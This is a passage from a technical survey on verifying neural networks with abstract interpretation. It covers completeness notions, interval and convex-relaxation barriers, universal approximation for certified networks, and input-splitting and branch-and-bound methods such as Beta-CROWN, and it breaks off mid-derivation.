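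*Abstract Extensionality* (Bruni, Giacobazzi and colleagues, 2020) shows that the programs for which a non-trivial abstraction is incomplete form a Turing-complete class, and connects this to code obfuscation. A network can be obfuscated similarly by adding to an output the difference of two identical neurons, which interval analysis bounded too loosely in the first toy network. This leaves the function unchanged but can loosen its interval bounds.

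### Completeness at a single input set

*Local completeness* requires ρ(f(S)) = ρ(f(ρ(S))) to hold for one chosen set S instead of all sets. Intervals are locally complete for |x| at {−5, 0, 5}, where both sides are [0, 5], but not at {−5, 5}, where the left side is [5, 5] and the right side is [0, 5]. If the next instruction divides by |x|, the analyser reports a possible division by zero for both sets, although only {−5, 0, 5} can cause one.

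Bruni, Giacobazzi and colleagues built a proof system on this notion, called Local Completeness Logic. It derives triples [p] c [q], where p is a set of states before the program c runs. The set q contains only states that c can reach from p, but has the same abstraction as the set of all such states. Any alarm about q is therefore true, and if there is none, the program cannot go wrong when started from p. For |x| and p = {−5, 0, 5}, the set q = {0, 5} has both properties.

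A verifier analyses a network for one input region at a time, so it does not need completeness at every set. If the region is a box, it equals its own enclosure, so the network taken as a single function is automatically locally complete there. Any loss comes from the layers inside the network. The analysis is exact, meaning it finds the smallest box around the outputs, if the transformer for each layer is locally complete at the set of values that reaches that layer.

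Whether the analysis is exact depends on the input region. For the network that computes |x|, inputs in [0, 1] produce only pairs of hidden values of the form (h1, 0). These pairs fill a box, so the analysis returns the exact range, [0, 1]. On [−1, 1], the same network and transformers give [0, 2], although the exact range is still [0, 1].

An analyst can sometimes confirm that nothing was lost by running the network on a few inputs, without knowing the inner sets. On [0, 1], the inputs 0 and 1 produce the outputs 0 and 1, the two ends of the computed interval, so no tighter interval is possible. The tested outputs serve as q. On [−1, 1], no test produces an output above 1, but tests alone cannot show whether the interval is too wide or the tests have missed the worst input.

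### Allowing a bounded loss

Most analyses lose something. Campion, Dalla Preda and Giacobazzi (2022), in *Partial (In)Completeness in Abstract Interpretation*, therefore limit the loss instead of forbidding it. One chooses a distance δ between abstract elements and a tolerance ε, and requires

δ(α(f(S)), f#(α(S))) ≤ ε.

For intervals of integers, δ can be the number of extra integers in the larger interval. For the input set {−5, 5}, the analysis of |x| returns [0, 5] instead of [5, 5], a loss of 5. For {−m, m} the loss is m, so no single ε bounds the loss for all inputs, but ε = m bounds it for every set of integers between −m and m.

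Campion, Dalla Preda and colleagues (2026), in *A Logic for the Imprecision of Abstract Interpretations*, replace the constant ε with a function that bounds the imprecision of the result in terms of the imprecision of the input. To check such a function, it is enough to try the *generators*, which are the smallest input sets with a given abstraction. For example, the generator of the interval [−5, 5] is {−5, 5}. Any other set with this abstraction contains both points, so its results include the generator's, and the loss is greatest at the generator. Campion and colleagues also give a program logic that carries the error bounds from one instruction to the next.

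Generators are less convenient for networks, because an n-dimensional box has at least 2^(n−1) of them, one for each pair of opposite corners. The unit square, for example, has {(0, 0), (1, 1)} and {(0, 1), (1, 0)}, among others. If we add the two coordinates, the box gives [0, 2]. This loses nothing for the first pair, whose sums are 0 and 2, but it is too wide for the second, whose points both sum to 1.

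The idea of an error function still explains where a loss of precision matters most. Excess width grows from layer to layer as the intervals do, unless a ReLU cuts it off, so a small loss in an early layer can widen the final bounds more than a large one near the output.

### Robustness as a form of completeness

Local robustness has nearly the same form as local completeness. Let η replace an image c by the set of its allowed variants, and let f map each image to its class. Then c is robust if f(η(c)) contains only the class f(c). With an abstraction ρ on sets of classes, the equation becomes

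ρ(f(η(c))) = ρ(f(c)).

η is an abstraction in the classical sense only if the sets of variants do not partly overlap. Rounding each pixel to one of eight grey levels satisfies this condition, since all images that round to the same result form one set. Balls of radius ε do not, because the variants of the variants fill a ball of radius 2ε.

*Adversities in Abstract Interpretation* (Giacobazzi, Mastroeni and Perantoni, 2024) uses ρ to describe which errors are acceptable. A classifier is *abstractly robust* if ρ gives the same result for an image and all its variants, even when the class changes. On CIFAR-10, for example, ρ could merge the six animal classes into one and the four vehicle classes into another. A perturbation that changes the predicted class from cat to dog is then acceptable, but one that changes it to lorry is not. To prove ordinary robustness for a picture of a cat, a verifier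 has to show that the cat score exceeds the nine other scores, but for the merged classes it is enough to show that it exceeds the four vehicle scores.

Giacobazzi and colleagues also characterise how far one has to limit the perturbation, or how many classes one has to merge, for a given classifier to be robust enough. They apply these weaker forms of robustness to state-of-the-art image classifiers in their experiments, whereas the work on local and partial completeness has mostly concerned programs.

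### Abstract Lipschitz Continuity

A function is Lipschitz continuous with constant k if inputs at distance d always have outputs at distance at most kd. Campion, Mastroeni and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Lipschitz Continuity*, impose this condition on abstractions of the inputs and outputs:

δ(ρ(f(x)), ρ(f(y))) ≤ k·δ(η(x), η(y)).

The two distances can differ, and x and y can be sets. One example is a simple malware detector that counts how often a certain byte occurs in a file. The input abstraction η ignores the order of the bytes, so reordering the file has no effect. The output abstraction ρ sorts the counts into bins of ten (0–9, 10–19 and so on), and the distance between two bins is the difference between their upper ends. Changing one byte changes the count by at most 1, which moves it to a bin at most 10 away, so k = 10. No smaller constant works, because going from 9 occurrences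 to 10 moves the count from the bin 0–9 to the bin 10–19.

If ρ is the abstraction for both inputs and outputs, and the distance is 0 only between equal elements, the condition implies completeness. Let y = ρ(x). Then x and y have the same abstraction, so the right side is 0 for any k. The distance between ρ(f(x)) and ρ(f(ρ(x))) is therefore 0, which means they are equal.

The implication also shows how strict the condition is, since an incomplete operation fails it for every k. On numbers, |x| is Lipschitz continuous with constant 1. On sets of numbers abstracted by intervals, it has no Lipschitz constant, because {−5, 5} and [−5, 5] are at distance 0 but their images, {5} and [0, 5], are not. Addition on boxes and almost every layer of a real network fail in the same way.

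A second theorem is more useful here because it allows the analysis to use a different input abstraction. Suppose f is Lipschitz continuous on numbers with constant k, and every point of the enclosure ρ(S) lies within d of some point of S. The best transformer's bounds are then off by at most kd. For |x| on {−5, 5}, k is 1 and d is 5, since 0 is the point of the enclosure furthest from the set. The analysis returns a lower bound of 0 instead of 5, so the error is exactly kd.

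The link to abstract robustness requires k = 0, because a positive constant allows the output to change slightly, and any change of merged class is a failure for a classifier. Campion and colleagues prove that k = 0 is equivalent to abstract robustness at every radius. Any two images are a finite distance apart when measured pixel by pixel, so only a classifier that gives all images the same merged class meets this condition. An ordinary Lipschitz constant for the scores is more informative. If class L scores m higher than class j at some image, and the difference between their scores has Lipschitz constant k, then class j cannot score higher than class L within a distance of m/k.

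Ordinary Lipschitz constants multiply when functions are composed, but combining abstract ones requires an extra condition. Let f(x) = x² + 1, and let the output abstraction record only the sign. The sign is always positive, so f has abstract Lipschitz constant 0. The function g(x) = x, with no abstraction, has constant 1. Their composition, also with no abstraction, is x² + 1, which has no Lipschitz constant on the real line. The two bounds can't be combined because the bound on f covers only the sign of the value that g receives. To combine bounds with constants k1 and k2, one must show that the distance used for the second function's inputs is at most t times the distance used for the first function's outputs. The composition then has constant k1·t·k2.

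Branches cause a further loss. Campion and colleagues analyse a single ReLU on one integer variable in the domain of signs. They measure the distance between two sets by counting the signs (negative, zero and positive) that one set has and the other lacks. Each branch has the constant 1, and their rule for joining branches adds the two constants to get 2, although the true constant is 1. Applying the ReLU L times in a row gives a derived constant of 2^L, even though the result is the same function as a single ReLU.

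With intervals, the rules fail even earlier, because they require each test to satisfy the condition separately and the test x > 0 does not. From {−5, 5} it lets through only 5, but from the interval [−5, 5] it lets through every integer from 1 to 5. So although max(x, 0) is complete as a whole, the rules can't prove this from its parts, and an analyst would have to add it as a basic operation with its own proof.

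The paper derives a constant for only one neural network component, the single ReLU. Its theory covers all inputs at once. Campion and colleagues leave a local version, which would treat one region at a time, to future work, along with domains that lack best abstractions, such as zonotopes.

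## What convex approximations provably cannot do for ReLU networks

As with |x|, the interval bounds on other functions depend on how a network computes them. Take the function that equals 1 up to x = 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1, and stays there. One can write it as

max(1 − x, 0) − max(−x, 0) or as max(1 − max(x, 0), 0).

On [−1, 1], interval analysis of the first formula gives [0, 2] − [0, 1] = [−1, 2]. The second formula gives [0, 1], which is exact. A program analyst usually has to analyze the program as written, but someone who trains a network can look for one that the verifier can bound tightly. Since 2019, several theorems have established how much this approach can achieve.

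### Some network always has nearly exact interval bounds

Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, proved the main positive result. Let f be a continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and let δ > 0. Then there is a ReLU network n such that, for every box B of inputs, interval analysis of n gives an interval n#(B) with

[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ n#(B) ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ],

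where [l, u] is the exact range of f on B. One network works for all boxes at once. If B is a single point, the statement reduces to the classical universal approximation theorem, which says that networks can approximate any continuous function.

The proof cuts the range of f into horizontal slices of height δ/2. For each slice, a subnetwork outputs 1 where f is clearly above the slice and 0 where f is clearly below it. The network n multiplies these outputs by δ/2 and adds them up. Each subnetwork clips its output to [0, 1], so interval analysis can lose at most δ/2 per slice. If f stays clearly above or below a slice on the whole box, interval analysis of that subnetwork is exact. So only four slices can lose precision, two near l and two near u.

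Each subnetwork adds up *bumps* on a fine grid over the inputs and clips the sum at 1. It has one bump for each grid rectangle on which f lies above the slice. A bump is a small network that equals 1 on its rectangle and drops to 0 before the next grid points. If f is clearly above the slice on B, then B fits inside one of these rectangles, whose bump has the interval [1, 1]. The other bumps are never negative, so the sum is at least 1, and clipping makes it exactly 1.

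Baader and colleagues illustrate this with f(x) = 3x − x³ on [−2, 2], using five slices and δ = 1.6. On the box [−1, 1], the exact range of f is [−2, 2], while the network's interval is [−2, 1.2]. The interval's upper end is below the maximum of f, which the theorem allows because the interval has to enclose only the outputs of the network n.

*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extended the theorem to most common activation functions, including the sigmoid. Their proof works for any function that never decreases and levels off on both sides, because a steep copy of such a function is almost a step, and steps can be combined into bumps. The ReLU doesn't level off on the right, but a composition of two ReLUs, max(1 − max(−x, 0), 0), levels off on both sides.

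Baader and colleagues conclude that for any accurate network there is another, about as accurate, that intervals can certify about as well as a complete verifier can certify the original. By their account, if training fails to find it, either the network was too small or the optimiser failed. The first is a serious possibility because both constructions grow exponentially with the number of inputs. For example, a grid with ten steps per pixel divides the space of 784-pixel MNIST images into 10^784 cells.

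### The complexity of approximating a range

Wang and colleagues also asked whether a cleverer construction could be efficient. They studied *range approximation*: given a network f from [0, 1]^m to [0, 1] with exact range [l, u], find an interval [a, b] such that

[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ [a, b] ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ].

If δ is at least 1/2, the answer a = b = 1/2 is always correct. For every smaller δ, even 0.49, the problem is both NP-hard and coNP-hard. The proof turns a logical formula into a network whose maximum is above 1/2 + δ if some assignment makes the formula true, and at most 1/2 − δ otherwise. Anyone who knows the maximum to within δ can therefore tell whether the formula can be made true.

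The difficulty of range approximation also has an upper limit, provided that the network runs in polynomial time and its inputs have finite precision. The exact range is [a, b] if there are inputs x and y with f(x) = a and f(y) = b, and a ≤ f(z) ≤ b for all inputs z. Since x and y do not depend on z, "there are" and "for all" can come in either order. Wang and colleagues write Δ2 for the class of problems that allow both orders, although textbooks usually reserve this name for a possibly smaller class. They call range approximation *Δ2-intermediate*, which means that it is in Δ2 and at least as hard as every problem in NP and coNP.

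Interval analysis takes little longer than running the network. An efficient algorithm that turned any network into one with nearly exact interval bounds would therefore solve NP-hard problems efficiently, which most computer scientists think impossible. The same holds for any other domain with a fast analysis. But the argument applies only to a converter that works for all networks, so training might still find a suitable network for a particular task.

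Depth alone can make verification hard. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) considers a block only four neurons wide that is applied repeatedly. Relaxing the limit on the number of iterations raises the complexity of verification from polynomial time through NP and NEXP to undecidability.

### Three points that intervals cannot handle completely

Suppose a network must classify three points on a line by the sign of its output: negative at −2, positive at 0 and negative at 2. Neighbourhoods of radius ε around the points do not overlap if ε < 1. Mirman and colleagues proved that for every ReLU network, there is some ε < 1 at which interval analysis fails to prove the correct sign on at least one of the three neighbourhoods.

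Suppose such a network f existed. It would be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so f(−1) = f(1) = 0 by continuity. Mirman and colleagues show that whenever a network maps two different numbers to the same value, there is an interval strictly between them for which interval analysis returns a range containing that value. So for some interval inside (−1, 1), the analysis cannot exclude 0, which contradicts the assumption.

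The proof of this fact uses induction over the operations in the network, and the addition case shows where the loss comes from. If two different pairs of numbers have the same sum, one number must be larger in the second pair and the other smaller. The centre of the box around the two pairs therefore has the same sum, so a much smaller box is enough to produce that sum.

A concrete network shows how this result fits with universal approximation:

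f(x) = 1 − 10·max(x − 0.9, 0) − 10·max(−x − 0.9, 0).

The network is positive exactly when |x| < 1, so it classifies all three neighbourhoods correctly for every ε < 1. On [−0.9, 0.9], interval analysis returns exactly 1. On [−0.95, 0.95], both maxima have the interval [0, 0.05], so the analysis returns [0, 1] and the proof fails, although the true minimum is 0.5. Replacing 0.9 by 0.99 and 10 by 100 moves the point of failure from 0.95 to 0.995. For each radius below 1, interval analysis can prove some network correct, but no single network can be proved correct for all of them. Universal approximation provides a network for a tolerance δ chosen in advance. As ε approaches 1, the smallest value of f on the neighbourhood approaches 0, so any fixed tolerance eventually becomes too large.

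Mirman and colleagues present their three-point theorem as an explanation for the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy. It supports this only weakly, because benchmarks fix a radius in advance and the theorem applies only if neighbourhoods of different classes come arbitrarily close to touching. If there is any gap between them, universal approximation guarantees that some network can be certified with interval analysis.

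Their second theorem allows gaps between the neighbourhoods, but it covers only networks with one hidden layer. The points lie at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with labels alternating between −1 and 1, and the network must output the correct label at each point. For a radius α between 0 and 1, interval analysis cannot prove any such network correct on all the neighbourhoods if there are at least ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points, which is 9 points for α = 0.5 and 25 for α = 0.1. However many points there are, some network with one hidden layer is still robust at all of them.

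The loss builds up because a neuron that has switched on stays on further along the line. A function that zigzags between −1 and 1 at these points changes its slope by 2 at each turn. After j turns, the active neurons have slopes of 2, −2, 2 and so on. These nearly cancel in the function, but interval analysis adds up their sizes and gets about 2j. On a box of radius α, the computed interval has a radius of about 2jα, which soon exceeds 1 as j grows. Some neurons can switch on towards the left instead, which spreads the excess over both ends of the line. With more layers, a later ReLU can clip off the excess, as in the construction of Baader and colleagues.

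### The single-neuron barrier

DeepZ, DeepPoly and similar methods keep relations between neurons, so the interval theorems do not apply to them. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, found a different limit. These methods all approximate the solution of a linear program in which a triangle replaces each unstable ReLU, and none can give a better bound than the exact optimum of that program. Salman and colleagues proved that a group of duality-based methods, which had looked potentially stronger, has the same limit.

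At the time, nobody knew whether this limit mattered in practice, because the fast methods might have been far from the optimum. Salman and colleagues therefore computed the optimum. They went layer by layer, solving linear programs for the smallest and largest possible input to each neuron, and then solved one more program for each wrong class. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes.

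They compared the results with a fast method published by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter in 2018, with PGD attacks, and with an exact solver limited to one hour per problem. The table gives the *robust error*, the share of MNIST test images that the network misclassifies either unchanged or after some allowed change. The networks have two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. Attacks give lower bounds on the robust error, and the two relaxation methods give upper bounds.

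| Training | Radius | PGD attack | Exact solver | Optimum with triangles | Fast method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On PGD attacks | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| With the fast method's bounds | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

For the network trained on attacks, solving the linear programs exactly lowered the upper bound by only about 10 percentage points. The exact solver lowered it by another 27 points, so at least 27% of the test images are robust but can't be proved robust by any method limited by the triangle relaxation. Salman and colleagues also looked for the largest provable radius around ten images from each dataset. On MNIST networks with ordinary or attack-based training, the smallest radius at which PGD found a misclassified image was 1.5 to 5 times as large. Some of that gap may be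 due to PGD missing misclassified images at smaller radii.

The triangle relaxation relates a neuron's output only to the weighted sum of its inputs. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) presents a tighter relaxation that still treats one neuron at a time but relates the neuron's output to its individual inputs. In experiments, a fast algorithm based on this relaxation did better than solving the triangle relaxation exactly.

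### The maximum of two numbers

The experiment left open whether better-designed networks could avoid the barrier. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) showed in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that they cannot when the bounds must be exact, even for a function as simple as max(x, y). No finite ReLU network that computes this function has exact triangle bounds on every box.

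The obvious network for max(x, y) computes y + max(x − y, 0). On the unit square, x − y ranges over [−1, 1], so the triangle relaxation gives max(x − y, 0) ≤ 0.5(x − y) + 0.5. The resulting upper bound on the output is 0.5x + 0.5y + 0.5, which reaches 1.5 at x = y = 1, although the true maximum is 1. Because the function never decreases in x or y, evaluating it at the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1) gives its exact range.

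To show that no other network does better, Baader and colleagues consider a small square around a point on the diagonal x = y. A finite network has finitely many linear regions, so they can choose the square so that every ReLU either never switches inside it or switches exactly on the diagonal. Within this square, they replace the network with one that has a single ReLU, without loosening the triangle bounds. The only network of this form that computes the maximum is y + max(x − y, 0), up to shifting and scaling, and its bound is too high.

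On a square with side s, the excess in this argument is s/2. The square may be tiny in a large network, so the theorem rules out exact bounds but not nearly exact ones. Universal approximation guarantees nearly exact bounds even for intervals.

If a method relates the ReLU's output to x and y separately, it can use the inequality max(x − y, 0) ≤ 1 − y, which holds everywhere on the unit square. The network's output, y + max(x − y, 0), is then at most y + (1 − y) = 1, and this bound is exact.

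For functions of one variable, Baader and colleagues found a clear order among the relaxations. For each relaxation, the table shows which piecewise linear functions have some ReLU network with exact bounds on every interval.

| Relaxation | Monotone functions | Convex functions, such as \|x\| | All piecewise linear functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | yes | no | no |
| DeepPoly, triangle | yes | yes | open in the paper |
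| All neurons of a layer jointly | yes | yes | yes |

### The universal convex barrier

Joint constraints on several neurons, as in k-ReLU and PRIMA, go beyond the triangle, and one can always make them tighter by considering more neurons. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, asked what happens at the limit of this process. They consider the best possible *layerwise* relaxation, which computes the convex hull of each layer's inputs and outputs together, with all neurons included. Even this method fails on a small network. Let x1 and x2 range over [−1, 1], and take

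```
a := -x1 - 1.5*x2 - 0.5
b := -x1 + 1.5*x2 - 0.5
u := max(a, 0)
v := max(b, 0)
y := |u - 1| + |v - 1|
```

where four more ReLUs compute the two absolute values.

We first find which pairs (u, v) can occur. Since a + b = −2·x1 − 1, the sum a + b is at most 1. If a and b are both positive, then (u, v) lies in the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). If only a is positive, then v = 0 and u can reach 2, at the input (−1, −1). If only b is positive, then u = 0 and v can reach 2, at the input (−1, 1). The reachable set is therefore the triangle plus two line segments, one along each axis from 1 to 2.

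On the triangle, y = 2 − (u + v), which is at least 1. On each spike, one of the absolute values is already 1. The true minimum of y is therefore 1.

The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both reachable, so any convex set that encloses the reachable set also contains their midpoint, (1, 1). No input produces this point, but y = 0 there. The constraints for later layers cannot exclude it, because they describe only how those layers act on their own inputs and must be sound for every point in the enclosure. Every layerwise convex method therefore returns a lower bound on y of at most 0.

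Mao and colleagues prove this in general. For every convex polytope of inputs with more than one point, and every T > 0, there is a ReLU network for which the best layerwise relaxation gives a lower bound at least T below the true minimum. Their proof uses a layer that computes max(x + 1, 0) and max(x, 0) for x in [−1, 1]. The layer's outputs form a bent path from (0, 0) through (1, 0) to (2, 1), and the straight line between the path's ends passes through (1, 0.5). The rest of the network outputs 0 at this point and at least T everywhere on the path.

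A second theorem shows that the computed interval can also be longer than the exact one by any chosen factor, so large weights in the last layer alone cannot explain the large absolute error.

Taking the convex hull of several layers at once gives exact bounds if the hull covers the whole network, but computing that hull is as hard as the original problem. Mao and colleagues prove that no smaller fraction of the layers is always enough, even 99%. They take a network for which the bounds are inexact and insert, between its two halves, layers that copy their inputs. Their example starts with five layers, counting affine steps and activations separately. Adding 55 copying layers in the middle brings it to 60, and a hull of 54 consecutive layers then never covers parts of both halves.

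A verifier could delete such copying layers before it starts, so this construction alone is no obstacle. The theorem shows that no fixed fraction below 100% is safe for all networks. Mao and colleagues extend the result to the sigmoid and tanh functions and checked all their proofs in the proof language Lean. The theorem does not directly cover semidefinite relaxations that relate all the neurons of a network at once.

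### Rewriting the network or splitting the input

Mao and colleagues describe two ways to recover exact bounds. One is to rewrite the network. In the example, y ranges over [1, 2], so appending the operation

1 + max(y − 1, 0) − max(y − 2, 0)

changes no output. The difference of the two maxima always lies between 0 and 1. This is a linear constraint that holds at every point, so the convex hull preserves it, and the best layerwise relaxation now returns exactly [1, 2]. The drawback is that one has to know the exact bounds to write down the operation, so this is a proof that a suitable network exists rather than a way to verify one.

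The paper presents rewriting as something that single-neuron relaxations cannot do. For one fixed input set, however, even intervals can do it if one nests the two steps:

1 + max(1 − max(2 − y, 0), 0).

This also leaves every y in [1, 2] unchanged. Whatever interval the analysis has for y, the inner maximum is at least 0, so the outer maximum lies between 0 and 1 and the result between 1 and 2. The theorem about max(x, y) concerns a stronger requirement, exact bounds on every box. Joint relaxations do have an advantage there, because they bound y + max(x − y, 0) exactly on every box and the triangle relaxation does not.

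The other way to avoid this limit is to split the input set into parts that remain convex through the layers. In the example, one cut along a = 0 raises the best layerwise bound from 0 to 0.5. On the part with a ≥ 0, the reachable pairs form the triangle and one spike, and their convex hull contains (1, 0.5), where y = 0.5. A second cut along b = 0 separates the triangle from the spike. Each part then produces a convex set of pairs, and the overall bound rises to 1, the true minimum.

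Tighter relaxations can reduce the number of parts. Mao and colleagues prove that the best layerwise relaxation never needs more parts in the worst case than a single-neuron one. For their network that computes the maximum of d numbers, the layerwise relaxation needs one part and the single-neuron one needs 2^(d−1), or 512 when d = 10. This comparison assumes that the single-neuron method keeps splitting until no unstable neuron is left. A robustness proof can stop as soon as every lower bound is positive, which may happen much earlier. The layerwise relaxation also takes longer on each part.

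### What follows for a particular trained network

Each barrier theorem either constructs a bad network for a given method or shows that no network is exact on every box. Neither kind determines how loose the bounds are for an already trained network. In Salman and colleagues' experiment, the optimal triangle bound was close to the true robust error for the network trained with the fast method's bounds, but very loose for a network with the same architecture trained on attacks. Measuring the looseness in a given case requires comparing the bounds with the results of attacks or an exact solver.

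A proof also doesn't need exact bounds. In the example on [−1, 1]², a layerwise method can prove y > −0.5 but not y > 0.5, although both are true.

When a proof fails, the theorems help to decide what to try next. Tuning the slopes of DeepPoly's lower bounds can improve the result only up to the optimum of the triangle relaxation. If that optimum is still negative, more tuning cannot complete the proof, and the verifier must either split the problem or use a relaxation tighter than the triangle. If the best layerwise relaxation also fails, adding joint constraints within single layers will not help.

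None of these theorems rules out image classifiers that are both accurate and provably robust. If some continuous function classifies the images robustly with a margin, universal approximation guarantees that some network can do the same and be certified by interval analysis. Whether such a network can be small enough to train is an open question.

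## Splitting a hard case into easier ones

Splitting the input set can give exact bounds where every convex enclosure of the whole set is too loose. Program analysts already dealt with false alarms in a similar way, by keeping cases apart instead of joining them.

### Powersets and trace partitioning

In an earlier example, joining the intervals [0, 1] and [4, 5] for x led to a false alarm about dividing by x − 2. A *disjunctive* or *powerset* domain stores a list of abstract elements, which stands for the union of their concretisations. If the list keeps [0, 1] and [4, 5] separate, the analyser checks the division on each interval and raises no alarm. But the list can double at every if-statement, so 20 in a row can produce about a million elements. A *bounded* powerset domain sets a maximum length and joins some elements when the list exceeds it.

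AI2's sets of up to 64 zonotopes form a bounded powerset domain. Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization and Abstraction*, give an example in which two zonotopes succeed and one fails. The inputs x1 and x2 range over [0, 1], and the network computes scores for two classes:

```
u  := max(x1 - 3*x2 + 1, 0)
v  := max(3*x2 + 1, 0)
yA := u + 1.1*v - 3
yB := v - u + 1.2
```

The task is to prove yB > yA. Only the first ReLU is unstable, and AI2 splits the shape there. If AI2 then joins the two pieces into one zonotope, the proof fails because the result contains a point where both scores are 1.2. If it keeps the pieces apart, neither contains such a point, and the proof succeeds. A better transformer can sometimes replace a split. Here, DeepZ's band is enough to prove the property with a single zonotope. It gives u ≤ 0.5(x1 − 3x2 + 1) + 1, so yB − yA is at least 1.1 − x1 + 2.7x2.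 The minimum of this bound is 0.1, which is also the exact minimum of yB − yA.

*Trace partitioning*, which Xavier Rival and Laurent Mauborgne described in 2007, separates cases by how the execution reached the current point. Consider

```
if x < 0 then s := -1 else s := 1
y := x / s
```

An interval analysis joins the two values of s into [−1, 1] and reports a possible division by zero. With trace partitioning, the analyser labels each state with the branch taken, analyses the division once for s = −1 and once for s = 1, and only then joins the results.

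Singh and colleagues used a form of trace partitioning with DeepPoly to prove that a network recognises a handwritten 3 after a rotation by any angle from −45 to 65 degrees, even if each pixel first changes by up to 0.001. The rotation algorithm computes each new pixel as a weighted average of nearby old ones. An interval analysis of this algorithm gives a box of images, and DeepPoly analyses the network on that box. They made four attempts:

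| Boxes given to DeepPoly | Angle intervals per box | Total time | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.4 s | no |
| 1 | 10,000 | 24 s | no |
| 220 | 1 | 5 min 52 s | no |
| 220 | 300 | 7 min 59 s | yes |

In the second attempt, the box fits closely around all the rotated images but also contains many images that are not rotations of the 3. In the third, each box covers only half a degree, but the interval analysis of the rotation is still too imprecise. The successful attempt divides each half-degree into 300 intervals, analyses the rotation on each, and joins the results before running DeepPoly. The number of parts stays manageable because the analysis has to divide only the angle, not the 784 pixels.

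### Refinement after a failed proof

In *counterexample-guided refinement*, a tool starts with a coarse abstraction and uses failed proofs to decide where to add detail. When a proof fails, the tool takes a counterexample from the abstraction and tries it on the real program. If the program violates the property, the tool has found an error. Otherwise the counterexample is *spurious*, and the tool refines the abstraction until it excludes the counterexample, then retries the proof. In the program above, the spurious counterexample is s = 0, and separating the branches excludes it.

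*An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019) applies this loop to a smaller *abstract network*, which the tool makes by merging neurons. Let x1 and x2 range over [0, 1], and take

```
h1 := max(2*x1 + x2, 0)
h2 := max(x1 + 2*x2, 0)
y  := h1 + h2
```

The merged neuron gets the larger of each pair of incoming weights and the sum of the outgoing weights, which gives h = max(2·x1 + 2·x2, 0) and y' = 2h. The inputs are never negative, so h is at least as large as h1 and h2, and y' ≥ y everywhere. Since y' never exceeds 8, the smaller network proves y ≤ 9. For the property y ≤ 7, it produces the counterexample (1, 1), where y' = 8. The original network gives y = 6 there, so the counterexample is spurious, and the tool splits the merged neuron again.

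Taking the larger weights is sound only if raising the neuron raises the output. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) describes how the tool therefore first splits each hidden neuron into four, according to the sign of the outgoing weights and whether increasing the neuron raises or lowers the output. The tool then merges only neurons of the same category. *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (2022) explains that the incoming weights of a merged neuron are the minimum or maximum of the original ones, depending on the category.

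*Abstraction and Refinement* (2022) adds an operation that removes a neuron, and its method chooses the refinement steps that restore the most accuracy at the spurious counterexample. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) describes how the verifier CORA merges neurons that have similar bounds over the input set. Merging makes each analysis faster but loosens its bounds, unlike splitting into cases, which tightens the bounds but requires more analyses.

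Charon, a tool by Anderson and colleagues, combines counterexample search with splitting. It first uses gradient descent to look for a misclassified input in the region. If it finds none, a policy learned from other verification problems uses the point that came closest to being misclassified to choose an abstract domain for the proof. If the proof fails, the policy also chooses where to cut the region in two, and Charon repeats the process on each half. Charon solved 2.6 times as many benchmark problems as ReluVal, an earlier tool that also splits inputs, and 16.6 times as many as Reluplex.

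### A branch-and-bound run

Charon is an example of *branch and bound*. The verifier computes a bound for the whole problem and stops if the bound proves the property. Otherwise it splits the problem into cases and repeats the procedure for each. Many verifiers split on the sign of an unstable neuron's input. The ReLU then returns its input in one case and 0 in the other, so the neuron no longer needs an approximation.

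The network from the DeepPoly example shows how this works. Let x1 and x2 range over [−1, 1], and take

```
a := x1 + x2
b := x1 - x2
u := max(a, 0)
v := max(b, 0)
y := u + v
```

The task is to prove y ≤ 2.5.

1. **Bound.** As before, u ≤ 0.5a + 1 and v ≤ 0.5b + 1, which gives y ≤ x1 + 2 ≤ 3. This is not enough.
2. **Choose a neuron.** The two neurons have equally loose bounds, so the verifier can choose either. It splits on the sign of a.
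3. **Bound the case a < 0.** Here u = 0, so y = v ≤ 0.5(x1 − x2) + 1 ≤ 2, which finishes this case.
4. **Bound the case a ≥ 0.** Here u = a, so y ≤ (x1 + x2) + 0.5(x1 − x2) + 1 = 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1. This still reaches 3 at x1 = x2 = 1.
5. **Split again.** Within the case a ≥ 0, the verifier splits on the sign of b. If b < 0, then y = x1 + x2 ≤ 2. If b ≥ 0, then y = 2·x1 ≤ 2. No case is left, so the verifier stops.

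The proof took three final cases and showed that y never exceeds 2, its true maximum. In a larger network, it matters a lot which neuron is split. One common heuristic, BaBSR, estimates how much each split would improve the bound. Another, filtered smart branching, computes actual bounds for the few candidates with the best estimates.

### Sign constraints on a graphics processor

In this run, replacing each split ReLU by 0 or by its input was enough. In larger networks, the verifier often also has to use the sign constraints to exclude some inputs. Suppose back-substitution has reduced the quantity of interest to 2x1 − x2, with both inputs in [−1, 1]. Its minimum over the whole square is −3, at (−1, 1). If an earlier split imposed x1 − x2 ≥ 0, this constraint rules out that point, and the minimum rises to −1.

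A linear-programming solver can take such constraints into account, but it is slow and hard to run in parallel on a graphics processor. Ordinary bound propagation is fast but ignores them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solved this problem with Lagrange multipliers. For any β ≥ 0, the term β(x1 − x2) is never negative where the constraint holds, so

2x1 − x2 ≥ 2x1 − x2 − β(x1 − x2) = (2 − β)x1 + (β − 1)x2.

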